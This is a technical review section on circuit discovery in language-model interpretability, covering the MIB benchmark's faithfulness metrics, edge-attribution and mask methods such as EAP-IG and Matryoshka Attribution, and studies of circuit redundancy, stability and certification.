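
### The cost of keeping a whole node

Node-level circuits are at a disadvantage because MIB counts a node as all of its outgoing edges. In GPT-2 small, the embedding has 445 outgoing edges, or 1.4% of the graph, so a circuit limited to 1% of the edges could not include it. Mueller and colleagues therefore scored the individual numbers in each node's output. In GPT-2 small, each output has 768 numbers, and each number counts as 1/768 of the node's edges.

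This finer division avoids empty circuits, but the circuit still sends each number it keeps along every outgoing edge, including ones that do not help.

Node-level attribution scored well on CPR in a few cases. For Llama on MCQA, node attribution with integrated gradients scored 1.87, while EAP-IG on edges scored 1.05. But the node-level method's CMD on the same task was 0.33, against 0.14 for EAP-IG, so its circuits strengthened the right answer but matched the model less closely.

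### Corrupted, average and learned replacements

Mueller and colleagues computed EAP scores with three replacements for the clean signal: corrupted values, averages over the dataset and learned vectors. They learned one fixed vector per node by gradient descent, starting from the node's average output and optimizing the model's performance on the task with that vector in place. This was meant to remove the node's information about the prompt while otherwise disrupting the model as little as possible.

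| Replacement used for scoring | CMD, GPT-2 on IOI | CMD, Qwen on IOI | CMD, Qwen on MCQA | CPR, Qwen on IOI | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted value | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Learned vector | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

Corrupted values gave the best CMD in all three cases. This is partly because MIB always tests the finished circuits with corrupted values, so scores computed with them estimate the effects of the same kind of intervention that the test uses. On the known circuit, where the comparison involves no ablation, averages and learned vectors did slightly better. Corrupted values are therefore the right choice for MIB's test, but these results do not show that they are generally better at finding a mechanism.

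### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models used MIB for a competition in 2025. Arad and colleagues report that three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but improved how edges are selected, and their CMD results were especially strong. Mondorf and colleagues had the strongest CPR results, using ensembles that combine the scores of several methods.

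The team tried three kinds of ensemble:

- The parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two forms of EAP-IG. Averaging worked better than taking the maximum, the minimum or a weighted average.
- The sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, so that mask training begins from a reasonable guess.
- The hybrid ensemble averages the scores from all four methods: EAP, both forms of EAP-IG, and the Edge Pruning run that began from EAP-IG scores.

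Averaging the methods' scores helps when their errors differ, because an edge that one method scores too high will get lower scores from the others, but it cannot correct an error that all of them share.

Arad and colleagues compare the entries' private-test scores with baseline figures identical to those Mueller and colleagues reported for the public test. The table therefore shows both baselines for EAP-IG with blended inputs.

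| CPR | EAP-IG, public | EAP-IG, private | Parallel, private | Sequential, private | Hybrid, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 1.85 | 1.89 | 2.11 | 2.37 | 2.43 |
| Qwen, IOI | 1.63 | 1.73 | 1.88 | 1.71 | 1.88 |
| Qwen, MCQA | 1.16 | 1.61 | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.19 |

The hybrid ensemble beats both baselines on IOI. On MCQA, it does slightly better than the public baseline but much worse than the private one. The team reported results only for these three combinations, all with the two smallest models, so the competition did not show whether ensembles also help in Gemma or Llama.

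Brunello and colleagues entered Isolating Path Effects, a method that scores complete paths from the input embeddings to the logits. Changing the signal on an edge affects every path that includes it. Their method instead changes the messages along one path to remove or corrupt only that path's contribution. This can separate a useful path from a harmful one even when they share an edge.

On IOI, the path method had a CMD of 0.02 and a CPR of 2.24 for GPT-2 small, but a CMD of 0.57 and a CPR of 0.35 for Qwen. Exact edge patching also performed poorly on Qwen. Measuring individual routes more precisely was evidently not enough to rank Qwen's edges well.

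### Learning a mask instead of scoring each edge

Mask methods replace the 0-or-1 switch of the faithfulness test with a number α between 0 and 1, called a mask, so the receiving node gets α zᵤ + (1 − α) z′ᵤ. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to minimise

change in the model's output + λ · number of edges kept.

The first term is often KL divergence from the full model. The second favours small circuits, and a larger λ gives it more weight. This training accounts for interactions between edges, because each edge's gradient comes from runs in which many other edges are already partly or fully corrupted.

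The finished circuit must either keep or remove each edge, so masks between 0 and 1 are a problem. During training, Edge Pruning adds random noise to each mask and stretches its range slightly beyond 0 and 1. It then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so many masks become exactly 0 or 1.

Uniform gradient sampling (UGS), the mask method in Mueller and colleagues' comparison, learns a probability θ that each edge belongs in the circuit. In each run, it usually keeps or corrupts the edge completely, but with probability θ(1 − θ) it draws a random mask value between 0 and 1. This happens in 25% of runs at θ = 0.5 and in 9% at θ = 0.9. UGS therefore uses partial masks most often on edges whose place in the circuit is still uncertain.

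UGS had a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in both GPT-2 small and Qwen. Its CPRs were 0.97 and 0.98, lower than EAP-IG's but close to 1, the CPR of a circuit that exactly reproduces the full model. UGS is designed to match the model rather than strengthen its preference. For the larger models, it didn't fit in 80 GB of GPU memory even with one prompt at a time.

### Matryoshka Attribution

An ordinary mask gives a circuit of one size, so finding circuits at ten sizes takes several training runs. Arora and colleagues avoid this with Matryoshka Attribution, which trains one ranking for all sizes at once. The name refers to Russian nesting dolls, since each smaller circuit fits inside the next. Each of the N edges has a score s, which starts at zero. Training repeats these steps:

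1. Choose a circuit size k at random between 1 and N − 1, and choose a pair of prompts.
2. Give each edge the mask α = σ(s + c), where σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Choose c so that the masks add up to k.
3. Run the model with those masks and compute M.
4. Run a backward pass and adjust the scores to raise M.

The table shows the masks for four edges with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Size k | s = 2 | s = 1 | s = 0 | s = −1 |
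|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.47 |

Each edge's mask rises with k, and the order of the edges never changes. After training, a circuit of any size k consists of the k highest-scoring edges.

Forcing the circuits to be nested probably makes them only slightly worse, if at all. Arora and colleagues trained two other mask methods separately at different sizes, on nodes instead of edges. On average, 97% of a smaller circuit's nodes also appeared in the larger ones with one method, and 90% with the other.

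### The first step and integrated gradients

Matryoshka Attribution is a mask method, but its first training step is closely related to EAP and EAP-IG. Write G for the rate at which M rises with an edge's mask. As with AutoCircuit's masks, this rate follows the EAP formula, but with the sign reversed because a larger mask keeps more of the clean signal:

G = (zᵤ − z′ᵤ) · ∇ᵥM.

A positive G therefore means that the edge supports the preference. The gradient comes from the masked run, however, not from the clean run.

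Raising one edge's score raises its own mask, but c must then fall to keep the total at k, which lowers the other masks. With η for the learning rate, the change in the edge's score is therefore

η · α(1 − α) · (G − Ḡ),

where Ḡ is a weighted average of G over all edges. An edge gains score only if restoring it helps more than restoring the average edge.

At the first step all scores are zero, so every mask has the same value, t = k/N. Because k is equally likely to take any allowed value, t is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The expected change in the score is approximately

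η ∫₀¹ t(1 − t) · [G(t) − Ḡ(t)] dt.

The integral averages gradients between a fully corrupted run and a fully clean one, as integrated gradients does. The factor t(1 − t) gives the most weight to runs halfway between them and none to the endpoints. Subtracting Ḡ shifts every edge's score by the same amount, so the order of the edges doesn't change.

This proof by Arora and colleagues applies to ordinary gradient descent, but they used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each update, for their main results. With the usual settings, Adam's first step depends only on the sign of G − Ḡ. The average CPR for edges on the validation set was 6.59 with Adam and 6.36 with ordinary gradient descent, so the choice of optimiser made little difference here.

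After the first step, Matryoshka Attribution measures each edge in a run where low-scoring edges are more corrupted than high-scoring ones. This seems to explain its advantage. In tests on nodes, a version without learning had an average CPR of 1.33, close to the 1.30 of integrated gradients, while the full method reached 2.06.

### Training cost and leaderboard position

For edges, Matryoshka Attribution trains for 5,000 steps per task, each with one pair of prompts and one backward pass. In the same comparison, EAP-IG used 500 to 5,000 backward passes and UGS used 7,000 to 114,000. MCQA has only 110 training prompts, so Matryoshka Attribution uses each one about 45 times.

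When Arora and colleagues published their results in September 2026, the method ranked first on MIB's official CPR leaderboard. It averaged 5.6 on the private test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and led on every combination of model and task. Arora and colleagues also compared edge methods on the validation set using compactness, their measure of how soon small circuits give the right answer.

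| Edge method | Average CPR | Average compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Edge Pruning | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 6.59 | 0.83 |

Matryoshka Attribution has by far the highest CPR, but EAP-IG's small circuits more reliably rank the right answer first. Choosing small values of k more often when training Matryoshka Attribution largely closes this gap and lowers its average CPR only slightly, to 6.29.

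In October 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that JuntaLearner, a method that learns which sets of components to patch together, did better than Matryoshka Attribution on CMD. They used MIB's public test set and scored nodes, so the result does not change the official ranking for edges.

### What a high score measures

A CPR of 5.6 means that the logit difference in the circuits, averaged over circuit sizes, is more than five times as large as in the full model. For GPT-2 small on IOI, Matryoshka Attribution's validation CPR was 10.59. If the full model's logit difference is 3.8, the circuits average about 40, which implies odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1, compared with about 45 to 1 in the full model.

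The training objective encourages this because it rewards any increase in M. The resulting circuits cannot also match the model closely. CMD is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, so it is always at least CPR − 1. Circuits with an average CPR of 5.6 must therefore have an average CMD of at least 4.6, while a random order of edges has a CMD of about 0.7. A user who wants to reproduce the model could train the method with KL divergence instead.

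The leaderboard win is therefore strong evidence that Matryoshka Attribution finds edges that together push the model towards the chosen answer, including on prompts it did not train on, but it isn't evidence that those edges describe how the model normally reaches its answer.

MIB also never tests whether the model needs the circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose corrupting the circuit and measuring how much performance on its task falls, then subtracting the average drop on other tasks. A circuit made of general-purpose components might score well on faithfulness but poorly on this measure, since corrupting it would harm many tasks. In tests on attention heads in three models, JuntaLearner scored better on this measure than EAP-IG and Matryoshka Attribution.

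When two circuits are the same size, the one more faithful by KL divergence may still reproduce the model's answers less well. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of circuits from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and an edge version of subnetwork probing. They ranked each pair by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 others. For Greater-Than, they counted valid years instead. The circuit ranked as more faithful gave worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

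Part of this disagreement is expected, because KL divergence measures the whole output distribution and the second test checks only the answer. The second test also ran each circuit with corrupted values on all other edges, so it does not directly show what the circuit does in the intact model. But Geng and colleagues found similar reversals with the logit difference, which MIB uses. A small lead in faithfulness is therefore weak evidence that one circuit is better than another.

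MIB tests whether a method can locate a circuit but not whether it can explain what the circuit's parts do, as *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes. A method could get full credit for finding the edge from an S-Inhibition Head to a Name Mover's queries without revealing that the signal along that edge shifts attention from "John" to "Mary".

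## Whether a high-scoring edge is part of the mechanism

Suppose EAP-IG ranks the edge from the S-Inhibition Head in layer 8 to the Name Mover's queries near the top of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. To conclude that this edge drives the preference for "Mary", a researcher needs four premises:

1. The clean and corrupted prompts differ only in what the researcher wants to study.
2. The score tracks the edge's exact effect.
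3. The edge's effect on its own reveals its role among the other edges.
4. The result holds for prompts outside the sample.

Whether the first premise holds depends on prompt design, since different name replacements expose different parts of the IOI circuit. The second often fails for EAP, but it takes the least compute to check, because patching one high-scoring edge exactly requires only one more forward pass per prompt. The third and fourth can fail even when the researcher measures every effect exactly.

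### Edges that cover for one another

The exact effect of patching a single edge leaves out that edge's interactions with other edges. The table shows M for four hypothetical pairs of edges. The interaction is the effect of patching both edges together minus the sum of their separate effects.

| How the edges work | Clean | First corrupted | Second corrupted | Both corrupted | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
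| Separate contributions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The second backs up the first | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | −0.7 |

In the last row, the backup edge has no effect while the first edge is intact, and it hides 70% of the first edge's importance.

Backup also occurs in models larger than GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, disabled attention layers during factual recall and found that another attention layer increased its effect to compensate. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data. Other parts of the model compensated for many of the heads in later layers, but a small change in the output remained. Neither study ablated edges.

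Backup can look like a reaction, in which an idle part switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are already active in the normal run, where they push against the answer. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers scaled the signal in these neurons by a factor λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (removed) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much later units contributed to the right answer. The contribution was close to a straight line:

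contribution = own + γλ.

If own is 1 and γ is −2, the unit opposes the right answer by 1 in the normal run, but supports it by 1 when the signal is gone and by 3 when the signal is reversed. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the method could test fit the same rule, all with negative slopes.

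If edges behave this way too, backup edges cause a different error from the one in the table. An idle backup edge has no effect in a clean run, so no method that scores edges one at a time can find it. An active backup edge has an effect, but looks like an opposing edge. Ranking by absolute score can keep it, but ranking by signed score discards it, along with the support it would give if other edges failed.

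Testing every pair of edges in GPT-2 small would take about 528 million experiments. A faster check is to corrupt one high-scoring edge, rescore all the others in that run, and see which scores change. This can find the backup in the last row of the table. It is unlikely to find two edges that are each sufficient, because neither scores high enough for a researcher to start with it.

Redundancy therefore mainly makes it unsafe to conclude that a low-scoring edge is irrelevant. If exact patching confirms an edge's high score, corrupting that edge does change the preference on those prompts. But the edge may still have a general role, such as supplying information that nearly all later nodes need.

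Testing a whole circuit takes interactions into account, but the replacement values outside the circuit also change what the retained nodes receive. Geng and colleagues made circuits of equal size by exchanging some edges of known circuits for others. On Greater-Than, the circuit with the worse answers had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. They then selected 100 persistent cases of this kind from several tasks and restored some of the intact model's signals, which reversed the ranking in 96 of them. A circuit's faithfulness score can therefore partly reflect how well the circuit tolerates the replacement values.

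### How much circuits change with the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it would change with a different sample. They measured exact edge effects on individual prompts in GPT-2 small, on the IOI and Greater-Than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. The standard deviation of an edge's EAP score often exceeded the score's mean. So the edges' real effects vary between prompts, and EAP's approximation adds more variation.

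Averaging reduces both kinds. If the standard deviation of an edge's score is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives an uncertainty of 5% in the average. If it equals the mean, the uncertainty is 10%. An edge far above the cut-off should therefore stay in the circuit, while edges near the cut-off can easily move in or out.

The researchers next used EAP-IG to build circuits from 100 bootstrap samples of one dataset, from newly generated datasets of the same kind, and from paraphrased prompts. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, as Hanna and colleagues had. Two circuits of 100 edges share 89 edges at an index of 0.8 and 72 at 0.56.

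| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
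| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

Bootstrapping changed the circuits most, which is odd because it should cause about as much variation as drawing new datasets of the same size. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the bootstrap circuits also gave a different answer from the model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for circuits from new datasets. The two experiments probably differed in more than how they sampled the data.

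Some of the circuits were also small, with between 3 and 33 edges when the researchers compared settings in the instruction-tuned Llama. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the index to 0.75. Instability also matters less in a circuit that doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour. The most informative result is therefore IOI in GPT-2 small, where the bootstrap circuits agreed with the model on 89% of prompts but had an average overlap of only 0.67.

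Changing the method's settings could have an even larger effect. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, summing the scores over prompts and using average replacement values gave a circuit of 28 edges, while taking their median and using corrupted ones gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared three edges but matched the model's answers about equally often, on 81% and 80% of prompts respectively.

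Varying the data and settings together produced 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small. Only 464 edges, less than 2% of the graph's edges, appeared in any of these circuits, and the circuits differed in which of them they included. Of the 464, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the edge from the layer 10 MLP to the output appeared in 92%.

### One task's circuit on another task

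Edges or nodes can also recur across prompts because the model uses them for every task. Li and Subramani tested for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, published in May 2026. They used six tasks (IOI, addition, Boolean logic, questions about colours and two sets of science questions) and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They scored nodes rather than edges, first attention heads and MLP layers, then individual MLP neurons.

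For each of 1,000 prompts per task, the single-prompt circuit was the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared in at least half of these single-prompt circuits. Consistency is the share of a single-prompt circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity is the fall in accuracy on 200 other prompts when the task's own circuit is set to zero, minus the average fall when each of the other five tasks' circuits is set to zero instead.

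| Measure | Scores from | Heads and MLP layers | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Consistency (median) | RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity | EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity | RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

At the level of heads and MLP layers, removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, whereas EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had only 0.23. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 nodes, 14 of them MLP layers. The main exception was addition. Ablating the nodes that were in its circuit but not in another task's removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

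These results weaken the common argument that tasks with overlapping circuits share an algorithm. Li and Subramani cite researchers who found that, in GPT-2 Medium, the circuits for IOI and a task about coloured objects had 78% of their heads in common, and who took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. But if unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions also share most of their nodes, the overlap may consist of general-purpose parts.

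Edges could still be specific to a task where nodes are not, because two tasks can use the same MLP layer through different connections. In the GPT-2 small experiments described earlier, which tested whether one task's edge circuit is enough for another task, some circuits failed and others partly worked. Li and Subramani instead tested whether the other task needs the circuit. Doing the same for edges would mean ablating one task's edge circuit and measuring how much performance drops on the other tasks.

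### Reporting variation and testing circuit claims

Méloux and colleagues recommend publishing each circuit with its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In their bootstrap results, only the circuit for the agreement task in GPT-2 small reaches 0.8.

Checking whether scores are stable across different samples of prompts takes little compute. EAP and EAP-IG average their scores over prompts, so you can store each prompt's scores and recompute the averages without running the model again. For 1,000 prompts in GPT-2 small, the stored scores take about 130 MB. A stable score can still be wrong, though. For example, EAP with KL divergence gives every edge a score of zero on every sample.

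*CIRCUS* (2026) applies a similar idea to the choice of threshold. It prunes an attribution graph in several ways and keeps only the edges that survive every time, so it loses any edge that matters in only some of the pruned versions. The resulting circuits were 28 times smaller than the union of those versions and retained 86% of the full graph's causal influence.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test the circuit's properties directly. They turned three ideals into statistical tests:

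- Equivalence: the circuit outperforms the model on about half of the prompts, give or take 10 percentage points.
- Independence: with the circuit ablated, the performance of the remaining edges is unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit changes its performance more than removing an edge from a random path added to it usually does.

They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier work:

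| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two transformers compiled from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were both more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness, so finding an edge in a published circuit does not show that the edge is necessary.

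A circuit passes each test unless the data show a violation, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real violation, so a failure is more informative than a pass. The minimality test also takes a lot of compute because it removes each edge of the circuit separately and, for IOI, compares the results with those for 10,000 random edges.

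*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) puts a confidence interval around a circuit's fidelity to the model. The interval remains valid even if a researcher checks the results repeatedly and stops when they are clear enough. In tests that included IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. The interval applies only to the chosen distribution of interventions.

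### Circuits with a certificate

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee that small changes to the dataset will not reverse the decision about an edge. Their method works with any algorithm for finding circuits, including EAP-IG:

1. Make 1,000 smaller datasets by deleting each prompt with probability p.
2. Find a circuit on each.
3. Certify an edge as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of these circuits, and as outside it if it is absent from more than that share.
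4. Leave all undecided edges out.

Suppose someone changes r prompts in the original dataset. A smaller dataset that omits all r of them is unaffected, which happens with probability pʳ. The share of circuits that contain an edge can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. A certified edge starts above τ, so it stays above one half if

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, which gives r = ⌊ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p⌋.

With p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, the settings for IOI in GPT-2 small, r is 9. After any nine insertions, deletions or substitutions, a certified edge would still appear in most of the circuits. It could still lose its certificate, because its share of the circuits could fall from above 90% to just over 50%. The argument therefore doesn't establish the stronger result that Anani and colleagues state, that the certified decision would not change.

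Certification made the circuits smaller. On IOI, EAP-IG reached its best accuracy with 30% of the edges, and the certified version matched it with 12.9%. On a simplified Greater-Than task, the figures were 4% and 1%. All these circuits answered every test prompt correctly. The comparison uses the circuit size at which each method was most accurate, so a smaller uncertified circuit might have done nearly as well. The researchers also chose p and τ separately for each task based on the results.

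A larger guarantee requires deleting more prompts. For Greater-Than, p = 0.99 gives r = 50, but the original dataset had only 100 prompts, so the smaller datasets contain one prompt on average and about 37% would be empty. If the empty datasets produce no edges, no edge can appear in 90% of the circuits, so the outcome depends on how the program handles empty datasets.

Running time is less of a problem. With stored intermediate results, certification took 2.4 times as long as a single run of the basic method, although Anani and colleagues measured this on an image model. The more important limitation is that the certificate concerns the procedure's output, not the edge's effect, so certification will confirm an edge that EAP-IG consistently overrates.

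*Provable Guarantees for Automated Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification to prove that a circuit's behaviour agrees with the model's throughout a continuous region of inputs. Anani and colleagues point out that such verification has so far been limited to small models and image datasets.

### When the model itself changes circuits

Some of the variation between circuits may be real. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, treats stability as a property of the model and uses it to study how well the model generalises. Sun scores each edge by the average change in performance when it is ablated, then compares the rankings across parts of a task.

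To study addition in Gemma 2 2B, Sun divided problems into 64 groups by the lengths of the two numbers, from one to eight digits each. The rankings formed roughly five families, including one for numbers of equal length, one for a longer first number and one for a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. Sun infers that the model does not fully use the fact that a + b equals b + a. A single circuit averaged over all 64 groups would hide these differences.

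This approach requires a new set of edge scores for every group, and the researcher has to decide how to divide the task. Stability correlates with performance but doesn't guarantee it. A rank correlation over the model's 79,000 edges depends heavily on edges with almost no effect. Noise in the scores can make two groups look different even when the model handles them the same way, so the researcher needs to compare the differences between groups with the differences between repeated samples from one group.
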